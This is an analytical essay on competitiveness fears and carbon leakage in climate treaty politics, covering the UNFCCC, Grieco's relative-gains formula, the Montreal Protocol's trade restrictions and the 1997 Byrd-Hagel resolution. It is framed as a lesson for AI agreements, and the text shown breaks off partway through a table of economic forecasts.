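# Competitiveness fears and carbon leakage in climate negotiations, and what they suggest for agreements on AI

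## Four reasons a state may refuse to limit its emissions

In climate politics, competitiveness fear is the worry that firms under an emissions rule will lose sales, investment or jobs to foreign firms outside it. Carbon leakage is a rise in emissions outside the regulated area caused by the cuts inside it. The two often occur together. If a government makes its steelmakers pay for their emissions, customers may turn to a mill in a country with no such charge. The first country then loses jobs, and the foreign mill burns the coal that the domestic one would have burned.

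Since the 1990s, governments have cited competitiveness and carbon leakage when refusing or weakening climate commitments, most often with China in mind. Opponents of binding rules on artificial intelligence now make much the same argument about China. How useful the climate record is for AI depends on why governments refused, and political speeches tend to mix several reasons. A state may stay out of an agreement because it can benefit from other states' cuts without making its own, or because it finds the agreement too expensive. It may believe that its cuts would only move emissions elsewhere. Or it may expect to gain from the agreement but refuse because a rival would gain more.

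### The 1992 convention and its groups of countries

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York on 9 May 1992, and it has been in force since 21 March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The parties left that level, and any binding national limits, to later agreements.

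In the preamble to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parties acknowledged that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that developing countries' share would grow. They drew from this the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" in Article 3.1. Under this principle, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but how much it must do depends on its part in causing the problem and on its means, so developed countries should take the lead.

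The annexes apply the principle by listing countries. According to the UNFCCC's membership guide, *Parties & Observers*, Annex I consists of the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD (the organisation of rich market economies) in 1992, plus Russia, the Baltic states and several other countries then moving from planned to market economies. Annex II contains only the OECD members. Nearly all other parties are classed as developing countries. That group has always been very mixed, and includes China, India, Brazil, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the poorest countries of Africa.

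The groups have different obligations. In Article 4.2, the Annex I Parties agreed to adopt climate policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing that aim. The Annex II Parties also agreed to pay the developing country Parties' reporting costs and the agreed extra costs of their climate measures. Under Article 4.7, how much the developing countries do depends on whether they receive the promised money and technology, and economic development and ending poverty remain their "first and overriding priorities".

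### The Berlin Mandate

At their first conference, held in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, the parties agreed that the industrialised countries' commitments under Article 4.2 were inadequate. They opened negotiations on a protocol, to finish at their third conference in 1997. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996), the negotiators agreed to consider a proposal from the small island states for a 20% cut in industrialised countries' emissions by 2005, and the protocol would introduce no new commitments for developing countries.

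India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* records why the developing countries had refused binding limits. They held that the Annex I Parties bore the historical responsibility, that developing countries had to spend their limited resources first on development and relieving poverty, and that they were less able to pay for reductions.

The exemption quickly drew objections in Washington. Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, reported that some members feared such a protocol "could disadvantage the United States economically and competitively in world markets". State Department officials replied that the convention had always included different commitments for different countries, and that the arrangement drew developing countries into counting and reporting their emissions. Critics also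 pointed out that the ministers' declaration from the second conference, in July 1996, made no provision for moving developing countries into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. Timothy Wirth, the under secretary of state who spoke for the United States at that conference, favoured what he called a "graduation to compliance". US negotiators stressed that any medium- or long-term goals the country was likely to support would require both developed and developing countries to take part.

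### Free riding, cost, leakage and relative gains

An invented example helps to distinguish the motives. In it, ten states of equal size can each make one cut in emissions. Each cut costs the state that makes it 5 and gives every state, including that one, a climate benefit worth 1. The total benefit of each cut is therefore 10, twice its cost.

If all ten states cut, each receives 10, pays 5 and ends up 5 better off. A state that stays out while the other nine cut receives 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a state does better by 4 if it makes no cut, since its own cut would cost it 5 and return it only 1. This is free riding, and a state that does it may still want the agreement to exist, as long as others carry it out. The temptation disappears if a state's own cut is worth more to it than the cut costs. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, judges that the United States was in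 that position on ozone depletion, where acting alone was worthwhile.

Suppose instead that one of the ten runs on coal, and a cut would cost it 12. Even if all ten cut, it receives 10, pays 12 and loses 2. It objects to the absolute cost, so it would refuse even if its refusal brought the whole agreement down, which a free rider would not want. The parties to the convention wrote Article 4.10 with such cases in mind. It concerns economies that depend heavily on fossil fuels and have serious difficulty switching. Fears about competitiveness mostly belong in this category too, since orders lost to foreign firms are part of the cost to a country of cutting its emissions.

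The objection from leakage is that cutting emissions brings less benefit. Suppose one state, B, is exempt, as China was to be, while A and the eight others cut. Without leakage, A receives 9, pays 5 and gains 4. If a quarter of every cut reappears as extra emissions in B, the climate benefit to A falls to 6.75 and its gain to 1.75. At a leakage rate of four ninths, about 44%, A gains nothing, and at 100% it pays 5 for no effect on the climate. Economists have since been able to use Europe's carbon market to measure whether leakage comes anywhere near such rates. Lost business doesn't prove leakage, because a factory that closes in A may be replaced by one in B that runs on cleaner power.

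Leaving leakage aside, B still gains more than A. B makes no cut, so it keeps the whole climate benefit of 9, and its factories take orders worth 1 from factories in the nine states that do cut. (A's share of the lost orders is already in its cost of 5.) B therefore gains 10, while A gains 4. A government that looks only at its absolute gains will accept the deal, but one that cares about relative gains may refuse because the deal leaves it further behind B, or less far ahead, than no deal would.

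### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this concern into a formula. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) responded to the "liberal institutionalists", who accepted that no world government exists to enforce promises between states but argued that international institutions could still help them cooperate. Grieco answered that they had overlooked an obstacle described by Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist, who had written that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" If two states divide a gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use the difference to damage or destroy the other. On this view states are "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will rise above them even if they do not want to rise above others themselves.

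The formula is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the value of the deal to the state once it has taken the gap into account, and it accepts if U is above zero. With k = 0 the rival drops out and only absolute gains count.

For A in the example, V is 4 and W is 10, so U = 4 − 6k. At k = 0.5 the deal is worth 1 to A, and it signs. At k = 2/3 A is indifferent, and at any higher k it refuses, even though the deal would leave it 4 better off. The gap favours B, which makes the deal more attractive to B. More generally, the state with the smaller gain refuses once k exceeds V/(W − V). When the rival gains twice as much, as in Waltz's case, this limit is 1. When the rival gains only a tenth more, the limit is 10, so only an extremely jealous or frightened state would refuse.

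A payment can make such a deal acceptable, and Grieco gives examples from European monetary and Nordic economic cooperation. If B pays A 1, the gains become 5 and 9, and A's limit rises from 2/3 to 1.25. If B pays 3, each gains 7 and the gap disappears. Under the climate convention, the money goes the other way, from rich countries that must cut first to developing countries that do not have to cut yet. That may well be just, but it widens the gap for a rich state with a high k.

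Grieco writes that a state will stay out, leave or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining relatively more, but his formula allows for cooperation in some of these cases. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) pointed out this discrepancy with an example in which the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7. The formula then gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state cooperates although its partner gains more than twice as much.

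Lieshout's other complaint matters more for climate. Grieco left out that a state has to compare the deal with what will happen if it refuses. A state facing destruction by an enemy will accept an alliance that benefits its ally more, because refusing would be worse. In the ten-state example, if the agreement collapses without A, signing is worth 4 to A. If the other eight would go ahead regardless, A would gain 8 without signing, so signing would make it 4 worse off. Under the same treaty with the same payoffs, whether a state has a reason to free ride can therefore depend on whether the others would carry on without it.

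Scholars disagree about what determines k. Grieco holds that it is above zero even between allies, and he cites two opponents who would confine it much more narrowly, Robert Keohane to contests over things like status and Charles Lipson to security relationships. Lieshout expects it to be highest between states that are close to each other and nearly equal in power, and low where one is far stronger. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) shifted the discussion from states' preferences to the constraints they face. In its model, a state's concern with relative gains rises and falls with those constraints, while its underlying preferences stay the same. According to a summary by E-International Relations, the constraint that matters is how much states would lose by fighting. Cooperation has poor prospects if they would lose little, but they can cooperate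 for absolute gains if they would lose enough to rule war out.

A state's degree of concern for relative gains, k, is therefore an outcome to be explained, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) puts it in discussing Powell's later work. We cannot explain the climate talks by simply assuming that k was high for the United States and China. Anyone who thinks it was high has to show how extra export orders for Chinese factories would come to endanger the United States, and that American decision-makers saw them that way. The argument is not absurd, since industrial growth pays for armies, but the danger would take several steps and many years to develop.

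### Why a refusal does not reveal its motive

Suppose A has no interest in B's gains, so k = 0, but its cut costs 12. If nine states cut, A receives 9 and pays 12. V and U are therefore both −3, and A refuses. To an observer at the conference, A looks the same as a state with a gain of 4 and a k of 0.8. Both vote no, and both may well complain in public that B is getting away with it.

The refusing state's demand that its rival accept limits too also does little to show why it is refusing. If B joins the other nine in the example, A's own gain rises from 4 to 5, no state remains for emissions to leak to, and the gap between A and B closes. So a state worried about its costs, about leakage or about relative gains has reason to make this demand. A free rider can also make it if it expects B to say no and wants an excuse.

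Better evidence comes from changes to a deal that ought to move one kind of state and leave another where it was.

| Motive | What should bring the state in | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | A penalty for staying out, or a rule that the agreement lapses without it | More cuts by other states |
| Absolute cost | Cheaper ways to cut, a looser target or compensation | A smaller gain for the rival, if its own payoff stays the same |
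| Leakage | Measurements that show a low leakage rate, or a charge on imports | Cheaper cuts, if they still achieve nothing globally |
| Relative gains | A smaller gain for the rival, even if nobody else benefits | A deal twice as large with the same split |

Clean tests of these motives are rare, but governments do sometimes receive compensation, looser targets or cheaper technology, and we can see whether they then drop their objections. Their motives also show in which rivals' exemptions they object to. A manufacturer loses as much when an order goes to South Korea as when it goes to China, so a government worried about costs should object to both countries' exemptions, in proportion to the trade at stake. A government worried about relative gains should object far more to an exemption for a potential enemy than to one for an ally.

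The questions that officials set their own experts are also evidence of what concerned them. Morrissey describes a US government team, under Everett Ehrlich of the Commerce Department, that had to work out in 1996 which reductions were achievable and how binding targets would affect American business and the economy. The team was studying V, but a government preoccupied with relative gains would also have wanted an estimate of W, meaning what China or India stood to gain. This evidence is only modest, because the team worked for an administration that favoured a treaty, and the resistance was in Congress.

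Ordinary haggling is one of two kinds of behaviour that can look like concern for relative gains. Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that when states divide a fixed good, every gain is relative, because more for one is less for the other. All states share the benefits of a stable climate, but they must divide the burden of achieving it. If the world must cut emissions by a given number of tonnes, other states must cut each tonne that China does not. A government that presses for a smaller share may therefore care only about what the cuts would cost it.

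The other is a sense of fairness. People reject bargains they think are unfair even when the other side's gain doesn't endanger them, and such a refusal would appear in the formula as a high k. The developing countries argued largely from fairness at Berlin, and American critics of the exemption also appealed to it.

The formula also treats a state as a single actor with a single V. A treaty worth 4 to a country as a whole may be worth −3 to its coal regions, and the country will refuse if those regions hold enough votes in the legislature. This refusal comes from domestic interests and need not involve any comparison with a foreign rival.

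### Do relative gains matter less when there are many states?

Nearly every country takes part in climate negotiations, which is a further reason to doubt that relative gains explain much. Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters less as the number of competitors grows.

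A simple calculation, which is not Snidal's own proof, illustrates the idea. Suppose a trade deal would give state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 10, and A compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states. If B is the only other state, A refuses once k, its concern for relative gains, exceeds 2/3. If there is a third state that gets nothing from the deal, the others' average gain falls to 5, and A refuses only if k exceeds 4. With a fourth state that also gets nothing, the average is 3.3, which is less than A's own gain. Signing then improves A's relative position, so the more A cares about relative gains, the more it should want to sign.

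Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model was more constructive but left out other important sources of states' sensitivity to gaps in gains. Powell defended working from alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints, and Snidal offered an additional proof that his central result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had objected to. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions if states compare percentage gains instead of absolute amounts and their number grows because an existing state breaks up.

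Climate agreements face a more direct difficulty. The trade deal leaves outsiders relatively worse off because they get nothing, whereas emission cuts benefit outsiders more than the states that make them. Suppose again that each cut brings every state 1, but that it now costs only 1.5 and just two states cut. Each of them receives 2, pays 1.5 and gains 0.5, while every outsider gains 2. With one outsider, a cutter that compares itself with the average of the others refuses once k exceeds 2/3. With eight outsiders, it refuses once k exceeds 3/8, so greater numbers make cooperation harder. A project record in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, makes the general claim that Snidal modelled only two cooperating states and that his conclusions fail for public goods among many states that care about both relative and absolute gains.

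The effect depends on how many states stay outside and on which of them a government compares itself with. In the earlier example, where nine states cut and only B is exempt, A's eight partners do as well as A. If A weighs all nine other states equally, it refuses only when k exceeds 6. If it looks at B alone, it refuses when k exceeds 2/3, as it would if the other eight did not exist. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still influence how states cooperate where a few of them dominate international politics. Relative gains can therefore explain American climate policy only if the United States compared itself with China in particular. The complaint that Morrissey recorded in 1996 concerned developing countries as a group and expressed a fear of harm to American business in world markets, which points to cost more than to a contest with a single rival.

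## The Montreal Protocol: an ozone treaty that also gave developing countries more time

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The treaty was easier on developing countries, yet when the US Senate approved it in 1988, no senator voted against it. In 1996, some members of Congress objected to a climate protocol that would require nothing new of developing countries.

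The main threat to the ozone layer was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners and as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift up through the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more people get skin cancer. Sunstein recounts that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and from 1983 the US government asked other countries to do the same. Since Americans had already given up these sprays, such an agreement would have cost them little or nothing. European governments resisted because they thought the science was speculative and industry had warned them that controls could eliminate tens of thousands of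 jobs.

In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the discovery put pressure on both sides to agree. At Montreal in September 1987, the Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998, with a freeze from 1992 on halons, a related group of chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out several CFCs altogether.

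### More time, and later money

India and China argued, much as developing countries would at Berlin, that others had caused the problem. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. But CFC use in developing countries was growing, and if the treaty left those countries out, the industry might move there.

The 1987 wording of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, allowed a developing country to put off its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. In the meantime its use could grow to that level, which for a country of a billion people is 300,000 tonnes a year. It would then make its cuts from its average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower, so a country whose use had grown would start from a higher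 level.

The Senate approved the protocol, including this delay, by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, according to *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* in the congressional vote database Voteview. Funding for developing countries came later, in June 1990, when the parties met in London, amended the protocol and set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying through this fund. In May 1991, George H. W. Bush asked the Senate to approve the London amendment in his *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. The fund began with $400 million, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

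Easier terms for developing countries were therefore not enough by themselves to make the Senate reject a treaty. In 1997 the Senate would demand that a climate treaty bind developing countries within the same period as the United States, and Sunstein observes that even the Montreal Protocol did not do this.

A delay is still different from an exemption. Under Montreal, developing countries had a ceiling from the start and would later have to make the same cuts as everyone else, whereas Kyoto set no limit for them at all. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls that "bizarre", given that China had added more coal-fired capacity in a single year than Britain's total installed capacity. A senator could accept a ten-year delay and reject an open-ended exemption without contradiction.

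The 1988 vote is also weak evidence about American fears of China in particular. China could expand its use of CFCs for ten years, but these chemicals mattered far less to an economy than fossil fuels did. Even a senator who worried a lot about China's relative gains might have seen no danger in letting it use more CFCs.

### How Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the treaty

The American company DuPont, then the world's largest CFC producer, warned that a phase-out needed to include as many countries as possible, or other manufacturers would relocate to states outside the agreement. Developing countries that joined were at least held to the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, which did not apply to countries that stayed out.

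The negotiators closed part of this gap by limiting both production and consumption. They defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes and uses 100 tonnes of CFCs and has to halve that. If the treaty limited only production, the country could make 50 tonnes, import another 50 from a country outside the treaty and use as much as before. World production would not fall, so the leakage rate would be 100%. Imports count towards the consumption limit, so the country has to do without those 50 tonnes. A limit on consumption alone would also have failed, because the country could have kept making 100 tonnes and exported half.

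UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the restrictions on trade with non-parties, the countries that had not joined the protocol. From the beginning of 1990, a year after the protocol took effect, the parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, so a manufacturer in a non-party could sell them only in non-parties. The manufacturer might try to get round the ban by exporting refrigerators that contained CFCs, but the parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, and each party had to ban imports of these from non-parties unless it had objected to the list. Building a CFC factory in a non-party would be harder too, because the parties undertook to discourage exports of the technology to non-parties. They also undertook to give no new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports of the equipment, except for equipment that recycled the chemicals or helped to develop substitutes.

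Consumers in countries outside the treaty also stood to lose. Under the 1987 wording, developing countries that had joined could no longer export CFCs to non-parties starting in 1993. UNEP's current *Article 4* extends the export ban to every party. A country with no CFC factories would have had trouble finding coolant for its refrigerators. Each time another country joined, those still outside had fewer suppliers and customers.

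The parties could exempt a non-party from the import bans if they determined that it was making the required cuts and had reported its data. The bans were therefore aimed at countries that did not make the cuts, whether or not they objected to signing.

The parties considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFC solvents. Barrett reports that experts found such a ban impracticable and that the parties never adopted one. Leakage therefore remained possible, because a factory in a non-party could use CFCs and sell such goods anywhere. With carbon dioxide, nearly all the trade that matters is in goods that do not contain the gas but whose production emits it, and Europe later faced this difficulty in designing its border carbon charge.

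### Barrett on the decision to join

Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that such trade restrictions can change a country's reasons for joining. Without them, countries that share an environmental problem are often in a prisoner's dilemma, with the same reason to free ride as the ten states in the earlier example. The restrictions can turn joining into a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others choose.

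The ten states can illustrate this, with invented numbers that are not Barrett's. As before, each cut costs 5 to the state that makes it and gives every state a benefit of 1. Suppose also that trade between any two states is worth 1 to each, and that parties stop trading with non-parties.

If seven other states have joined, a state that stays out receives 7 from their cuts but loses 7 in trade, so it ends with nothing. If it joins, it receives 8, pays 5 for its own cut and loses 2 in trade with the two states still outside, which leaves it with 1. It is better off joining. If only six others have joined, staying out still leaves it with nothing, but joining leaves it 1 worse off, so it stays out. Once seven have joined, then, the rest have reason to follow, and when all ten are in, each gains 5 and would lose all of it by leaving. (Montreal's restrictions covered only the controlled chemicals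 and some products, so real countries had less trade at stake, but the cuts were cheap too.)

Reaching the turning point is difficult because a state that joins alone loses heavily. The protocol's starting conditions helped. President Reagan noted in a statement that it would take effect only if at least 11 nations with two-thirds of world consumption ratified it (Reagan Library, 1988). A government that ratified early therefore did not risk cutting itself off from most of the market.

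Other countries also have to believe that the parties will carry out the threat. Threats of trade sanctions are often hard to believe because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that leakage made this threat believable. If a party kept buying from non-parties, their growing production would cancel out its own cuts, so it had a reason to enforce the ban even if doing so hurt it. Leakage makes it less worthwhile for one country to act alone, but it can help a large group of countries keep cooperating.

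According to Barrett (2008), the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. When Russia indicated that it might not comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade, and Barrett judges that this worked. By 2009, 196 governments had ratified the protocol (Libecap 2013, *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*).

For some of these governments, a trade threat without compensation would have been harsh. Sunstein suggests that countries where most people have dark skin, and so a lower risk of skin cancer from ultraviolet light, had relatively little to gain from the treaty. A country that would lose by making the cuts objects to their absolute cost, and threatening it means coercing it into a bad bargain. Barrett thinks the Multilateral Fund made the threat fair by covering such countries' costs. But he doubts that payments achieve much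 without enforcement, because someone has to make sure the rich countries keep paying.

It is hard to tell how much of Montreal's success the trade restrictions explain. Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s were "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior". National income and two measures of national tastes accounted for most of the differences between countries. Many of these countries might therefore have made the same cuts without a treaty.

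This weakens the case that the treaty caused the early cuts. It matters less for explaining why almost every country eventually joined, since the import ban began only in 1990 and mattered most to countries with little reason of their own to cut. Some governments may also have cut early because they expected binding limits, a possibility Sunstein raises.

### What the United States stood to gain

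The American estimates also suggest that some countries had good reason to cut, whatever other countries did. Sunstein compares what prominent analysts expected the two treaties to bring the United States. His Montreal figures are EPA estimates from the time, taken from a book by Barrett. His Kyoto figures draw on a 2000 study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The amounts are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

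| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The estimated benefits of the Montreal Protocol depend on forecasts of Americans' health over nearly two centuries. The EPA projected that without controls there would be more than five million deaths from skin cancer and 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. It expected a 50% cut in CFCs to reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cases. The agency put a money value on the lives and illnesses and used a low discount rate, which counted distant benefits at close to their full value. Other choices would have given a much smaller total. But the EPA would have had to overstate the benefits by a factor of 170 for the treaty to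 be a loss to the United States. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the factor would have been 65.

The United States still had a strong interest in what other countries did. According to the projections in Sunstein's article, the world would lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100 the losses would be 50%, 49% and 1.2%. American cuts alone would therefore have delayed the losses by a few decades, but growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere, especially in developing countries, would eventually have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing. This gave the United States a strong reason to bring developing countries into the treaty, even ten years late.

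The $325 billion estimate of Kyoto's cost assumes that industrialised countries can trade emission allowances with one another. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost at $852 billion with no effective trading and $91 billion with worldwide trading, and even the lower figure is more than seven times the benefit. Other estimates varied widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill by 2010, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 a year per household. Sunstein considers the industry figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they were heavily publicised.

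The benefit is small mainly because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the Kyoto Protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein explains that past emissions would go on warming the planet, the targets were only slightly below 1990 levels, and China, India and other developing countries had no limits. The zero for acting alone is his own rough assumption. Since the figures describe Kyoto as governments signed it, with China exempt, we can't tell from them how much better the deal would have looked if China had been bound.

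Sunstein concludes that perceived self-interest explains why the United States led on ozone and refused on climate. He assumes only that senators had a rough sense of who would pay and what the country would get, not that they studied the estimates. On ozone, he notes, analysis did affect a decision. In 1987 the White House budget office resisted strong controls and the EPA wanted them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost, which helped settle the dispute. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part, since American producers expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, which the European Community suspected they had already developed in secret.

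Objections from companies and other governments also faded as the expected cost of controls fell, which fits the view that they objected because of cost. American industry began to accept international controls in 1986, apparently because it had made progress with substitutes. European governments resisted the 50% cut in 1987, but a few years later, after Britain's main producer had come to see a market for substitutes, they wanted CFCs eliminated altogether.

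If the estimates for Kyoto were roughly right, the United States could expect to lose even if every party complied, so it was not a free rider in the sense of the ten-state example, where every state gains if all of them cut. A trade penalty like Montreal's would have had to cost the United States more than $313 billion to make joining the better choice. Such a penalty would also have raised the question of fairness that the Multilateral Fund addressed for poor countries.

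### Magraw's reply

In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Daniel Magraw disputes both the numbers and the idea that they drove American policy. Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US government official from 1992 to 2001, argues that scientists knew far less about climate change than about ozone. They could not say how far temperatures would rise, how clouds would respond or what the likelihood was of a catastrophe such as the end of the Gulf Stream. Economists also cannot put a meaningful price on many of the likely harms, including damage to ecosystems, cultures and human rights.

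He also thinks Kyoto should not be judged in isolation, because its supporters meant it as one stage in a series of agreements. Developing countries had refused binding targets until the industrialised countries showed they would cut their own emissions. If Kyoto had led China to accept a limit later, much of its value would have come from that limit, which Sunstein's $12 billion figure leaves out. Magraw concludes that cost-benefit estimates for Kyoto are so speculative and incomplete that they are meaningless.

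Sunstein can accept much of this, because his claim is about what Americans believed at the time, and he concedes that Kyoto might have led to a broader agreement. Magraw challenges him more directly with an account of how the government worked. From his own experience, he denies that any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role. Departments with different mandates fought over climate policy, and he writes that the Clean Air Act prohibits the EPA from basing decisions on cost-benefit analysis.

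Magraw blames the politics of the period instead. The Congresses from 1997 to 2006 were fiercely opposed to regulation, and powerful members supported coal. The George W. Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry and disliked binding international law. The Senate had been reluctant to approve environmental treaties since the mid-1990s, and had not approved even the Law of the Sea convention, which industry, the military and both presidents supported. Magraw also corrects Sunstein's claim that the Senate rejected Kyoto, since neither Clinton nor Bush submitted it. His title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, where one of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign and Bush replied that it wouldn't be "cool", according to three people who were there.

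Magraw is an insider with strong views, and several of his reasons apply only to the Bush years, so they do not explain why the Clinton administration held the treaty back. His reasons are also partly about cost, since members of Congress who defended coal were defending industries that would have paid for the cuts. Still, he blames domestic interests and ideology more than a judgement about the country as a whole. He does not list a fear that China would gain more than the United States.

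### Sandler's comparison

A stable climate and an intact ozone layer are both global public goods, so every country benefits from them whether or not it has helped to pay. Yet the ozone and climate treaties had drastically different results. *Environmental cooperation* (Sandler, 2017) therefore concludes that the properties of a public good do not fully explain whether countries cooperate. It finds a milder contrast between two regional agreements on air pollution. The Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions succeeded, while the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides achieved less and took longer.

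Libecap attributes the difference to how hard it is to reach and keep an agreement. In his view, countries are less likely to agree if the science is uncertain, if they value the result differently, if some know more than others about who is polluting and complying, or if they expect cheating and new polluters. Magraw's complaint about uncertainty fits this explanation well, as does Sunstein's evidence that Americans valued the two treaties very differently. Montreal's negotiators also tried to discourage new polluters by closing the parties' markets to CFCs made outside the treaty, while Kyoto's negotiators put no such restriction on trade with countries that stayed out.

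## The Byrd-Hagel resolution of July 1997

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on what a climate treaty would have to contain. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, sponsored it with Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators' main demand was that China and other developing countries accept limits too. Any of the motives for refusing a treaty could have led them to demand this, so we can't infer their reasons from the vote alone. Many of them explained their reasons in the debate.

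### The two conditions and the vote

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) declared that the United States should not sign an agreement, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that set new limits for the Annex I Parties unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" by developing countries to limit or reduce their emissions "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and called for any treaty sent to the Senate for approval to include an analysis of its costs and an explanation of the laws it would require.

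Developing countries could have met the first condition without cutting their emissions, since a commitment to "limit" emissions might only slow the growth in emissions. In the preamble, the senators called the exemption in the Berlin Mandate "environmentally flawed" and warned of lost jobs, trade disadvantages and higher energy prices. They named five of the exempt countries: China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea.

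The resolution expressed only the "sense of the Senate" and had no legal force, so the president could still sign a treaty that broke both conditions. But a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) lists five senators as absent, three of whom were among the resolution's 65 sponsors. Even if all five had supported a treaty that broke the conditions, 62 of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution would have had to reverse their position.

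The debate lasted about two hours. Hagel had more speakers than time, so he encouraged colleagues to put their statements in the printed record, where American negotiators could read them before talks in Bonn the following week. The senators were therefore addressing foreign governments as well as voters at home, and had reason to sound tough to both.

### Jobs, factories and home states

Byrd said he could not support a treaty that made only half the world pay for reducing emissions while developing countries were free to pollute and "siphon off American industries". When he introduced the resolution in June, he had said that the limits would apply only inside the Annex I countries, so a company could escape them by moving its factory and taking the jobs with it (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 98*, 1997). "We have seen too much of that already in West Virginia," he added.

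Other senators described the likely losses in their own states. Mitch McConnell said that 25,000 jobs in Kentucky depended directly on coal and that another 30,000, at General Electric, Ford and Toyota plants, would be at risk. Mike Enzi spoke for Wyoming, which produced more coal than any other state. Pat Roberts warned Kansas farmers about higher diesel and fertiliser prices. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland said her one compelling reason to support the resolution was jobs.

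These objections are to absolute cost, but mostly to the cost for a particular state or industry. Every state has two senators, so the senators from 17 states can block a treaty, however much the rest of the country would gain from it.

If cost was the main obstacle, cheaper ways to cut emissions should have made a treaty more acceptable, and for several senators they did. John Kerry of Massachusetts asked Byrd about emissions trading, under which American companies could pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere instead of making all their own. Byrd agreed that it could reduce the cost to American industry, and suggested buying credits from Russia. Max Baucus of Montana pointed out that a similar American scheme for sulphur dioxide had cut emissions at less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted. But Hagel said he opposed emissions trading in any form, which is hard to explain if he cared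 only about cost.

### The economic forecasts

Senators supported their warnings with forecasts from consultants, trade unions and the government. The table gives the main ones as they appear in the Congressional Record.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the United States | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
| Charles River Associates, an economic modelling firm | Growth 1% a year lower, rising to 3% in later years | Hagel |
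| Charles River Associates | GDP 3.3% lower and unemployment 0.25% higher | Jack Kemp, in an article Hagel put in the record |
| AFL-CIO, the trade union federation | 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs lost | Hagel, McConnell, Craig Thomas |
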